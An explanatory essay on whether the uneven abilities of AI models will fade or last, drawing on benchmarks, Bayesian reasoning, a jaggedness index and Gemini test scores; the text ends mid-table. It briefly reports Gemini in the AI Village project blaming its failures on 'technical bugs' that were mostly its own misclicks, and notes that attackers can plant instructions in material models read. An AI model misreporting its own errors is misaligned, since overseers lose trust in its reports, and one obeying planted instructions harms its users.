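# How to tell whether the uneven abilities of AI models are transient or lasting

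## What do people mean by transient or lasting jaggedness?

Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI model's abilities across tasks, judged against how people do on the same tasks. A model can do expert work in one area and fail in another at something most people find easy. Hardly anyone disputes that current models are jagged, but people disagree about whether the unevenness will fade as models improve (the transient view) or remain marked even as they get better overall (the lasting view).

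AI systems showed both extremes of ability in November 2026. They helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). In the same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones at the front that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but models from more than one developer get it wrong.

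The top five models in the study got 96% to 98% of single attempts at such tasks right. But their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for succeeding every time, across repeated runs and closely related versions of a task. Each starting prompt had also caused at least one of five models on a trial panel to fail, so the scores don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

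The term goes back to 2023, when Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied knowledge workers using AI and found that people's sense of a task's difficulty did not predict whether AI could do it. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, recalls in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that they named this the "Jagged Frontier". Morris, Altman and colleagues trace the idea to an earlier observation, Moravec's paradox of 1988, in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper. According to the paradox, machines need relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception.

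### Some basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA, for instance, consists of PhD-level questions that a web search will not answer. A model family is the successive generations of models from one developer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, are two generations of Google's Gemini family.

The harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls what information the model receives and keeps, and what actions it can take. Its effects can be hard to separate from the model's own abilities. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes an online project called AI Village in which models with computer access tried to sell merchandise. Gemini reported that a series of technical bugs was causing its troubles, but nearly all of them turned out to be Gemini clicking in the wrong place. The cause could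 have been the model itself or a harness that gave it a poor view of the screen. Kelly and colleagues avoid this problem by using single prompts with no outside tools.

A human baseline is the human score that testers compare a model against. Morris and colleagues suggest using either a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. The choice matters because a model may program better than the typical adult but worse than a professional. Since people's abilities are also uneven, they treat a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern. A model that was above or below people by the same amount on every task would count as perfectly smooth.

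### Three claims behind one word

Someone who calls jaggedness transient may mean any of three things:

- The spread shrinks towards zero. Spread here is the standard deviation of one model's scores across a fixed set of tasks.
- Every known gap eventually closes. A gap is a kind of task on which a model does much worse than its general level would suggest, and it closes when models reach a stated human score on it.
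- The floor passes human level on all tasks. The floor is a model's level on the tasks it does worst.

These can come apart. The invented scores below use a scale with no maximum, on which a typical person gets 100 for every task.

| | Typical person | Model today | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 100 | 160 | 480 |
| Writing software | 100 | 120 | 360 |
| Reading charts | 100 | 80 | 240 |
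| Counting objects in a photo | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Floor (lowest score) | 100 | 40 | 120 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 0 | 45 | 134 |

Every score triples. The later model beats a typical person at every task, including counting objects, but the spread of its scores also triples. On a logarithmic scale, which compares scores by their ratios, the spread stays the same, so it has not shrunk by either measure. A model that scored 90 on all four tasks would have no spread but would still trail people on every one.

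Closing every known gap also doesn't guarantee a higher floor. In this example, the later model catches up with people on both tasks where today's model trails them, but it may score 30 on a fifth kind of task that nobody has thought to try. Shane Legg's test for "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence that handles the cognitive tasks most people can do) includes a search for such tasks. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he would recognise minimal AGI only if a system passed a suite of typical human tasks and teams of people then spent months looking for weak points and found none.

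Some people expect even the weakest abilities of AI models to pass human level, but don't expect the unevenness to go away. The writer Tomas Pueyo drew a widely shared sketch of this view, in which human ability stays mostly fixed and a still-jagged AI frontier grows past it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes the camp behind the sketch as accepting the jagged frontier but thinking it will soon stop mattering. Coey (2026) argues in *On Jaggedness* that if models are very uneven, their average and best performance will be far beyond people's by the time their worst performance matches it, so anyone who watches only the worst cases will notice late.

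### Why unevenness might last

Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives four reasons to expect jaggedness to continue. One is that some tasks are easier to check than others. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a reward signal reinforces whatever led to success. Mathematics and programming provide good reward signals, so developers can do this at great scale. Toner sees nothing comparable for business strategy, where results may take years, or for planning several children's summers around camps that differ in their dates, reviews and which friends are attending.

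Context is another. A codebase is text that a programmer can paste into a model's context window, the material the model can take into account at one time. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown and has to know how to use several clumsy portals, which guidance is out of date, and whom to email or phone for an exception. A model built for that office would probably have to be rebuilt for the next one.

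Some settings also contain people who want the AI to fail. Online shops and armies have such opponents, but a scientist using AI for research does not. Attackers can still hijack models by planting instructions in material the models read.

Toner also thinks the boundary between physical and cognitive work is blurrier than it looks. Robots can already mix and measure some candidate materials on their own. Toner's husband, a chemist, works by building a part, finding that it does not quite suit its purpose, and building another. A senior colleague could in theory advise him over a video call, which would make the advice a "cognitive" task, but the colleague would draw on decades of handling equipment.

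These reasons explain much about which jobs will lag, but less about easy-task failures, meaning tasks that most untrained people solve and a leading model reliably does not. Counting mugs without steam is easy to check, all the context fits in one picture, nobody is trying to trick the model and the task requires no physical work. The same is true of an example in Toner's own talk, where models that got around half of GPQA right struggled to say whether two lines crossed once or twice. These failures seem to have something to do with vision. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on their test, and that extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text.

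Toner does not say that lasting jaggedness is permanent. She thinks it is compatible with AI becoming better than people at most or all things in the long run, and with severe disruption in the short run. She objects to focusing only on the long-run outcome, because the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will affect who gains power and who has to cope.

Morris and colleagues also believe that jaggedness will probably last, and they call it a structural property of current architectures and of the way developers scale them. Their evidence for this is fairly weak. They cite work on abilities that appear abruptly as models grow, which other researchers have attributed to the choice of metric, and a 2013 finding that neural networks have intrinsic blind spots. Neither finding is evidence of whether the unevenness would survive a change of method. The paper itself contributes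 a way to measure jaggedness, including a single-number index.

### Why it might fade

Toner's main example of the opposite view is a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, put GPT-2 at roughly the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-schooler. His reasoning appears in the abstract of a seminar he gave that September (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). Computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or about tenfold a year combined, and turning chatbots into agents brought further gains. He expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

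School ages suit children, whose reading, arithmetic and ability to count objects develop more or less together. A model's abilities may not develop together, and a chart with one vertical axis can't show that unevenness. Toner interprets the axis as implying a view about jaggedness, but the trend could hold for average ability while the gaps between abilities stay as wide as before.

Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, argues for the transient view. In *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* (2026), he objects to people who expect AI to keep improving at what it already does well but learn nothing else. AI could not write working code until 2021, when it managed only short snippets and still could not do arithmetic reliably. By 2026 it was settling century-old conjectures weekly. From this trend, Dickens concludes that "AI will soon learn to do the things it's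 currently bad at". He does not claim to know which skills will come or in what order.

This record is good evidence that known gaps close, but weaker evidence that the spread between a model's strongest and weakest skills shrinks, since the strongest can improve faster than the weakest. His examples also draw heavily on code and mathematics, where work is easy to check and Toner would expect rapid progress anyway.

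*What AI can currently do is not the story*, from the research group Epoch AI, recounts how deep learning disproved an earlier prediction within about a decade. The prediction was that computers would be productive, relative to people, only where someone could specify the problem and measure success. This is a good reason not to assume that today's weak spots are fixed. But Epoch AI also grants that clear specifications still matter because they make reinforcement learning easier, which is close to Toner's point about checking.

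Another argument is that if models could do all the work of improving models, they could work on whatever they were still bad at. Dickens also relies on this argument, saying that AI is already good at helping to build better AI, so AGI should follow unless progress hits a natural limit or people stop it. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a 60% or greater chance that AI models will do AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

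Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research is not sufficient for superintelligence, and calls the inference that general ability would follow almost the default story of AI progress. Toner's point about checking applies here too, because an automated researcher would still need some way to tell whether a new model plans events better than the old one.

Morris and colleagues concede that they may be wrong and that jaggedness could be an artifact of the present moment. A sufficiently advanced AGI, they write, might direct its own learning to remove any *relative* deficits. That outcome is much more demanding than the one Dickens predicts, because it would bring the spread in abilities close to zero. Dickens's prediction requires only that models become good at what they now do badly.

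### What a few weak points can do

If AI ends up better than people at everything, the unevenness of its lead may not seem to matter. Mollick replies to Pueyo that AI may never surpass people at every task, and that even small weaknesses can stop it from taking over a job. He points to memory, since language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. If that proves hard to fix, they could be superhuman in many areas and still unable to do much of what people do.

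His best example is a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which synthesise the medical studies on a question. The work took two days instead of roughly 12 work-years, and the AI was more accurate than human reviewers. But it could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those omissions made up less than 1% of the errors, but they meant a person still had to be involved.

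Coey gives the arithmetic behind such cases. Suppose a job succeeds only if every step does. Its chance of success is then the product q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the chance of getting one step right. With ten steps at 99% each, the job succeeds about 90% of the time. If one step drops to 50%, the job succeeds only about 46% of the time. If a person who gets that step right 95% of the time takes it over, the figure recovers to about 87%. A jagged model that is unreliable alone can therefore be very useful alongside people, provided someone can split the job into steps and knows which one to hand over.

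Some of Mollick's bottlenecks don't concern ability. Clinical trials, for example, need patients and time no matter how capable the AI is or how even its abilities are.

When the obstacle is a weakness in the model, Mollick expects developers to work on it, as they did with mathematics. He borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "reverse salient" for the one problem that holds back a whole system. Image generation was an example. Models could already summarise a book well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the slides were dull. Presentations suddenly improved once Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw a whole slide as a picture with legible text. Mollick expects many more sudden improvements like this, but he also expects jaggedness to remain, because each one so far has revealed more places where people are needed. Mollick would therefore predict that a gap can close suddenly,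 as Dickens would.

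## What does each view predict?

Mollick and Dickens both expect sudden fixes, so the next one will do little to settle whether jaggedness lasts. An observation helps decide between two views only if it is more likely under one than the other.

### Weighing an observation

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates two hypotheses. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

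odds after = odds before × P(observation if transient) ÷ P(observation if lasting)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of an observation's probabilities under the two views, not on their size. An observation with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001 counts exactly as much as one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, because the ratio is six to one in both cases. A surprising event is no evidence for either view if it is equally unlikely under both.

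Suppose someone starts with even odds between the two views, and developers then fix a famous failure within a year. Developers want to remove an embarrassing failure in either case, so let the probability of the fix be 0.8 if jaggedness is transient and 0.7 if it is lasting (both numbers are invented). The ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.14, so the odds move from 1:1 to 1.14:1. This raises the probability of the transient view from 50% to 53%.

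Researchers then report that finding a new easy-task failure takes ten times as much effort as before. Suppose this result had a probability of 0.6 if jaggedness is transient and only 0.1 if it is lasting. The ratio is 6, so the odds that jaggedness is transient rise to about 6.9:1, a probability of 87%. It would take 14 independent fixes of famous failures to move the odds as far. If the effort had not risen tenfold, the two probabilities would have been 0.4 and 0.9, and the probability that jaggedness is transient would have fallen from 53% to 34%.

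Much of the evidence people cite is like the famous fix. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI passed documented expert baselines on a growing number of tasks between 2023 and 2026, including graduate-level science questions. These were bounded, well-specified tasks with answers people could evaluate, the kind on which Toner would predict fast progress.

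### Why the ratios can't always be multiplied

Multiplying the ratios for several fixes is valid only if the fixes are independent under each hypothesis, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out. In general, the probability of two observations is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second *given the first*. Twenty independent fixes, at 1.14 each, would give odds of about 14:1. But if one improvement in vision fixed all twenty failures, the other nineteen fixes were almost certain under either view once the first had happened, so the odds stay near 1.14:1.

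A British murder trial shows how large this error can be. Two of Sally Clark's babies had died, and an expert witness squared the estimated frequency of one cot death in a similar family to get 1 in 73 million for two. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death in the same family much more likely. It added that two murders are also rare, and that the jury needed to compare the two explanations.

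Tests of jaggedness can overlap in the same way. Researchers may calculate both the spread of a model's scores and the improvement in its weak skills from the same benchmark results. If several developers buy similar training data and the same gap closes in all their models, those results are not independent evidence.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has agreed on the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that hypotheses stop being testable if experts differ widely over how probable each one makes the evidence. This could happen to "jaggedness is transient" because the phrase has three meanings. Someone who means that even the weakest skills will pass human level should expect failures on easy tasks to become hard to find. Someone who means only that every *known* gap will eventually close has no particular reason to expect that, and would not accept the 0.6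 above.

### Predictions for seven tests

The table uses four new terms. A scaling slope is the rate at which a skill improves as computing power, general capability or time increases. A targeted fix is training, data or tooling that a developer adds to remove a particular known failure. A sibling task is an unpublished task that needs the same skill as a task models are known to fail, but looks different. A test is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

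| Test | If jaggedness is transient | If jaggedness is lasting | Fits both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Falls over several generations on the same tasks | Stays level or grows | Falls on a saturated test, where strong skills have no room to improve |
| Scaling slopes | Weak skills improve faster than strong ones | Weak skills improve no faster than strong ones | Every skill improves |
| Clustering | Failures share a few causes, and fixing one cause removes many failures | Failures have many unrelated causes, or share one that resists fixing | Failures share a cause that nobody has yet tried to fix |
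| Closure speed | Obscure failures close quickly too | Famous failures close quickly but obscure ones stay open for years | A famous failure closes within a year |
| Closure without targeted fixes | Sibling tasks close along with the known failure | The known failure closes but its siblings stay open | The known failure closes |
| Search cost | Rises many times over | Stays about the same | Rises a little as people use up their obvious ideas |
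| Model families | The same gaps close in every family | Some gaps stay open in most families, or close in one and not in others | Every family closes a widely publicised gap |

The clustering row is the hardest to interpret. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces many surprising failures to a short list of missing abilities, such as metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility. It grants that developers may patch any single example. If the list is right, failures should cluster, but clustering alone doesn't show whether they will last. A developer who worked out how to train metacognition could remove a large group of failures at once, but the whole group would remain if nobody could work it out.

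The spread can also change for reasons mostly unrelated to either view. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pre-training data may smooth out a model's abilities, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may make them more jagged. A developer who changes the balance between the two could raise or lower the spread for one generation of models without starting a trend.

### What if new gaps replace the old ones?

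A third hypothesis is that known gaps close while new ones appear just as fast. This resembles what One Useful Thing describes, where each jump in ability leaves more places where people are needed. If so, Dickens would be right that AI learns to do what it currently does badly, but its abilities would remain uneven.

The number of open gaps is a stock, like the water in a bath, and depends on what flows in and out:

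open gaps next year = open gaps now + gaps found − gaps closed

Suppose there are 100 open gaps at the start, and each year developers close 80% of those open when the year begins. The table shows two hypothetical cases over three years. In one, researchers find 80 new gaps every year, and in the other, the number they find halves each year.

| Case | Year | Open at start | Found | Closed | Open at end |
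|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady discovery | 1 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| | 2 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| | 3 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Falling discovery | 1 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| | 2 | 100 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| | 3 | 60 | 20 | 48 | 32 |

Developers work equally fast in both cases, and after one year nobody could tell the cases apart. By the end of the third year, the number of open gaps is unchanged with steady discovery but has fallen by two-thirds in the other case. Developers close more gaps with steady discovery (240, against 208) because they have more to close. Anyone who counted only closures would therefore see slightly more progress in the case where the number of open gaps never falls.

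Closing gaps faster still helps. If researchers find 80 gaps a year and developers close 40% of the open ones each year, the number of open gaps settles at 200, because 40% of 200 is 80. Doubling the closure rate to 80% halves that number to 100. But even if developers closed every gap within a year, about 80 would always be open as long as researchers kept finding them at the same rate.

In the earlier example, the probability that a famous failure would be fixed is 0.8 under this third hypothesis, the same as under the transient view. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and no number of fixes could distinguish the two. The effort needed to find each new failure could, because under the third hypothesis the same effort keeps finding failures at a steady rate, so the effort per failure does not rise.

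The number of gaps found can be misleading, though, because it rises when more people look and falls when they lose interest, even if the models stay the same. It also depends on whether a researcher lists twenty similar failures as one gap or twenty. And a new model can fail at something its predecessor could do, which adds to the count just as noticing an old gap does.

### How a cause leads to a prediction

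A theory about the cause of jaggedness can give more specific predictions than either view alone. Shu and Wei (2026) propose in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* that jaggedness comes from how training distributes improvement across skills. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, through many small updates. Each update follows the direction that most quickly reduces error on the training objective, so a skill improves only to the extent that this direction also reduces error on that skill.

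Shu and Wei define a skill's share of an update as:

Eᵢ = |∇Cᵢ · g| ÷ Σⱼ |∇Cⱼ · g|

Here Cᵢ is the model's score on skill i, ∇Cᵢ is the direction in parameter space that raises that score fastest, and g is the gradient of the training error. The numerator measures how far the update moves skill i, and the denominator adds up this quantity over all skills. If programming gets 90% of every update and chart reading gets 10%, programming gains nine times as much. Training twice as long with the same shares doubles both gains and the difference between them.

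The main theorem concerns J, the variance of the skills' gains over a period of training. It gives J a minimum that rises as the division of updates becomes more uneven:

J ≥ α² × Var(W) − error

Wᵢ is the total push that skill i receives, which is the sum of its shares of all the updates, weighted by their sizes. α is the least that one unit of push can add to a skill, and the error term shrinks as the individual updates get smaller. A second theorem treats the total push across all skills as a fixed budget, so giving more to one skill leaves less for the rest. But Shu and Wei note that two skills may rely on the same internal machinery, in which case an update for one also helps the other. Skills can also interfere with each other.

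The theorems assume that scores change smoothly as the parameters change, that to a first approximation no update makes any of the skills worse, and that the gain from a unit of push stays between fixed limits. Even under these assumptions, the proof of the main theorem has a gap, because it shows that each skill gains at least a certain amount but treats this as a guarantee about the difference between skills. Suppose programming receives 3 units of push early in training, when each adds 1 point, and chart reading receives 1 unit later, when each adds 3 points. Both gain 3 points, so J is zero, but the formula puts it at 1 or more, apart from the error term. The result holds if a unit of push always adds the same amount.

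The budget theorem shows only that the guaranteed minimum gain for the other skills falls, so their actual gains may not fall.

Shu and Wei did not measure any real models. They acknowledge that there is no single correct list of skills, and that their first-order approximation may miss abilities that form late or depend on combinations of other abilities. J also compares a model with its earlier self rather than with people, so a model with a high J may not be jagged in the usual sense.

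The theory is still useful because it can be tested. Shu and Wei predict that an uneven division of updates early in training will forecast uneven skills later better than the model's size does. They also predict that making a model bigger while keeping the same narrow objective will improve its skills broadly but leave them uneven, and that adding an explicit objective for a neglected skill will speed up its development. Testing the first prediction requires access to a training run. Outsiders can get some evidence on the other two by checking whether weak skills catch up only after developers work on them.

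If Shu and Wei are right, jaggedness will persist for as long as training objectives stay narrow, and may fade if developers broaden them. Their theory therefore doesn't clearly predict that jaggedness will last, and someone who accepted all of it would still have to forecast what developers will do.

An economist's model starts from a different cause and gives different predictions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats what an AI knows as pylons scattered at random under a bridge. The AI is reliable near a pylon and has to guess in between, so long spans are dangerous. In the simplest example, the spans are 2 and 8 metres long, and doubling the density of pylons cuts them to 1 and 4 metres. Both spans are safer and the difference between them has fallen from 6 metres to 3, but the longer span is still four times the length of the shorter one. Jaggedness would therefore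 appear to be fading if researchers measured the difference, but not if they measured the ratio.

The two theories also disagree about where failures should occur. Gans's pylons fall at random, so failures should be scattered, whereas Shu and Wei would expect them to cluster in the skills that the training objective neglects. Gans notes, however, that pylons could be sparser in some regions, which would produce persistent weak areas and make the two theories harder to tell apart. In Gans's basic model, extra pylons never make any task less reliable, so a new AI model that failed at something its predecessor could do would count against that version of the theory.

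Evidence for any such cause is easier to get in small systems. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) trains small networks on an artificial prediction task that depends on certain hidden sums, then checks whether the networks have learned the sums and how this relates to their mistakes. The researchers can do this because they built the task. People rarely know which intermediate steps a task needs when they study a large model, so it remains a guess that a cause of failures in a small network also explains failures in Gemini or Claude.

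### Setting thresholds and dates beforehand

The predictions in the table are still too loose to score. If the search cost rises fourfold, supporters of the transient view can point to the increase, and supporters of the lasting view can point to the failures people are still finding. The predictions also need dates. Without one, "every gap will eventually close" can never be proven wrong, because a gap that is open in 2030 might close in 2031. The lasting view has the same problem, since its supporters can always wait for one more failure to appear.

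The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their design and planned analysis before they see any results. It seems to make a large difference. In parapsychology, the study of claimed psychic abilities, *Study preregistration* found statistically significant support for 16% of preregistered hypotheses and 46.6% of the others. The studies weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so preregistration may not explain the whole gap.

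AI researchers can go further and commit to the rules of a test before the models they will test exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this on March 25, 2026. After trying their method on 14 existing models, the researchers fixed the datasets, settings, scoring thresholds and rules for excluding results. They also limited the future models that would count to mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, without special-purpose variants. Six eligible models came out later, and the researchers tested them under the rules they had already published. The same approach would work for most of the seven tests.

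Predictions about AI abilities are hard to word precisely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and in August she scored them in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). One was that AI would probably be able to organise a birthday party for about 20 children. She could not tell whether it had come true, because AI might have been able to do it if anyone had gone to the trouble and expense of setting it up. Another was about writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science venue. AI had found the mathematics by then, but people doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper unaided.

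Cotra also noticed that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which biased her list towards tasks that tend to be easier for AI. A test of jaggedness built the same way would omit many of the weaknesses that Toner expects to last, and so would favour the transient view.

Opponents can also agree on a test. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024) sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by that date, ranging from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. They agreed to appoint a panel of judges and suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. These are good terms for a bet about general ability, but they would not settle whether jaggedness lasts, because AI could make the discoveries, fail to follow the film and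 still win Brundage the bet. A bet about jaggedness would also need to require a minimum result on the AI's worst task.

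## Is the spread of scores within a model shrinking?

If uneven abilities are transient, the spread of scores within a model should shrink over several generations. In the most detailed series of scores so far, covering six Gemini models, the spread more than halves in percentage points but hardly changes in log-odds (the logarithm of successes divided by failures), a scale that does not squeeze together scores near 0% or 100%. The same results therefore support either the transient or the lasting view, depending on the scale.

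### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a single number, J, for the jaggedness of a model. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give the same tasks to the model and to a sample of people. For each task, subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by the human standard deviation σ. The result is a z-score, z = (x − μ) ÷ σ, so a z of 2 means that the model is two human standard deviations above the average person.
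2. Clip the z-scores at a limit C, such as 3. Anything above C becomes C, and anything below −C becomes −C. This stops one vastly superhuman result from swamping the rest, and avoids infinite values on tasks that people cannot do at all.
3. Take the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across all N tasks: J = √[(1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²], where z̄ is their mean. J is 0 for a perfectly smooth model and can't exceed C.
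4. Subtract the previous generation's J from the new one. A negative result means that the models are becoming smoother.

Their worked example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

| | Human mean | Human SD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
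| J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

J falls by about 0.6, so Gemini became less uneven on these two tests. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and leave real estimates to later research.

With two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z-scores. Its fall shows only that Gemini's visual puzzle-solving gained on its contest mathematics. J could easily have risen on a different pair of tests.

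The tests' maximum scores also left little room for a different result in this example. The AIME has 15 questions, so the highest possible z is 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached 1.99. Its mathematics z-score could rise by only 0.51, while its puzzle z-score could rise by 2.59. Even perfect marks on both tests would leave J at 0.47 rather than zero, because a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1 gives a z of only 1.57.

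The two tests also compare Gemini with different people. The mathematics baseline comes from people who sit the AIME, who are far better at mathematics than most adults, while the puzzle baseline comes from a broader group. Compared with typical adults, both models might well reach the limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then still fall, from 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro, but both models would look considerably more jagged.

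Clipping causes a different problem by hiding differences between scores above C. Suppose a future model has a z of 4 on one task and 12 on another. With C = 3, both become 3 and J is 0, the score of a perfectly smooth model. Without clipping, J would be 4. Any model that is at least three standard deviations above people on every task gets a J of 0, however much its scores vary, so J must eventually reach 0 if models' lowest scores keep rising.

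Measuring the spread after clipping scores at a limit, C, is acceptable for someone who only wants to know whether models still trail people anywhere. It is a poor measure for someone who, like Coey, worries about how far the best abilities have pulled ahead, because clipping removes that difference. Morris and colleagues suggest tying C to a meaningful human level, such as the 99.9th percentile (a z of about 3.1). They also mention the median absolute deviation, which measures the typical distance from the median. It needs no limit because it barely responds to outliers, but for the same reason it would mostly ignore one or two extreme weaknesses, which are often what people mean by jaggedness.

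### Intelligence tests for models

The index needs tests with reliable human norms, which intelligence tests have. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) adapted parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard clinical test, for six older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Clinical psychologists scored the answers. The scale sets the human average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15.

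The models scored between 114 and 145 on verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which includes visual puzzles and spotting what is missing from a picture, five of the six scored between 50 and 58, below the first percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.

These scores are enough to calculate J across the three areas. GPT-4 Turbo scored 136, 150 and 50, which gives z-scores of 2.4, 3.3 and −3.3. After clipping at ±3, its J is 2.7, close to the highest possible value. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's J is lower, at 2.0, because it matched the average person on a visual subtest about balancing weights and came fairly close on another. All six models got the same very low mark for finding the missing part of a picture.

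So models of that generation were extremely jagged by human standards. But several models scored at or near the top of the Wechsler test's range on working memory and at or near the bottom on perceptual reasoning, so the test could not have measured much stronger working memory or much weaker perceptual reasoning. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote a new set of tests for comparing generations.

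### Six Gemini models on nine subtests

The AIQ Benchmark has 428 multiple-choice items in nine subtests, and some are far beyond what people can do. The Wechsler memory tests stop at eight or nine digits or letters, while the AIQ versions use sequences of up to 1,600. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave the benchmark to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six subtests.

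| Gemini model | Vocabulary (184 items) | Algebra in text (39) | Algebra in images (39) | Reversing digits (18) | Pattern completion (45) | Anomaly detection (49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 95.7 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 28.9 | 53.1 |
| 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 61.5 | 28.2 | 55.6 | 35.6 | 55.1 |
| 2.5 Flash | 98.4 | 87.2 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 89.7 | 69.2 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
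| 3.0 Flash | 98.4 | 94.9 | 92.3 | 100 | 84.4 | 69.4 |
| 3.1 Pro | 99.5 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 100 | 80.0 | 79.6 |

The other three subtests also concern memory and have 18 items each. Every model from Gemini 2.5 Pro onwards got full marks on all three.

The two algebra subtests make a good comparison because they use the same mathematical framework and differ mainly in how they present the problem. In an easy item, three yellow triangles balance three purple crosses, and the task is to find what balances one yellow triangle. One version describes the scales in words and the other shows them in a picture. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15 percentage points higher with words. The gap widened to 33 points with 1.5 Pro, then narrowed to 3 points with 3.0 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 items right in both versions.

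Galatzer-Levy and colleagues take the earlier gap as evidence of an architectural bias towards language, but they also mention a simpler possibility, that the models had too little visual training data. The simpler explanation fits how quickly the gap closed. Even if the architecture did cause the gap, the limit was temporary, since later Gemini models overcame it.

Anomaly detection, which requires the model to find the essential element missing from a picture, improved more slowly. The first three models scored 53%, 55% and 53%, and the next three scored 63%, 69% and 80%. Errors fell from 23 to 10 out of 49. In their abstract, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call visual-perceptual organisation "largely stagnant", which is fair for the first three models but not the next three. Elsewhere in the study they describe the improvement as slower, which is more accurate.

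They also gave the tests to six OpenAI models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, and report similarly uneven progress in visual reasoning. Two of those models could not process images, so the visual trend is based on four.

The study's main statistical analysis cannot show whether the unevenness changed, because it gives each subtest a single difficulty for all models and assumes that the odds ratio between any two models is the same on every subtest. For example, it estimates that Gemini 3.1 Pro had about 52 times the odds of a correct answer that 1.5 Flash had, and it applies that ratio to all nine subtests. Evidence on whether the spread changed has to come from the raw scores.

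### The same scores on two scales

In percentage points, the standard deviation across the nine subtests falls from 19.4 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 8.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

To repeat the calculation in log-odds, take the number of correct and incorrect answers on each subtest, add half an item to both, divide one by the other and take the natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln[(correct + ½) ÷ (incorrect + ½)]

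The extra half added to each count is a standard correction that avoids dividing by zero when a model gets a perfect score. On anomaly detection, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 26 items right and 23 wrong, which gives ln(26.5 ÷ 23.5) = 0.12.

| Subtest (number of items) | 1.5 Flash: correct | Log-odds | 3.1 Pro: correct | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
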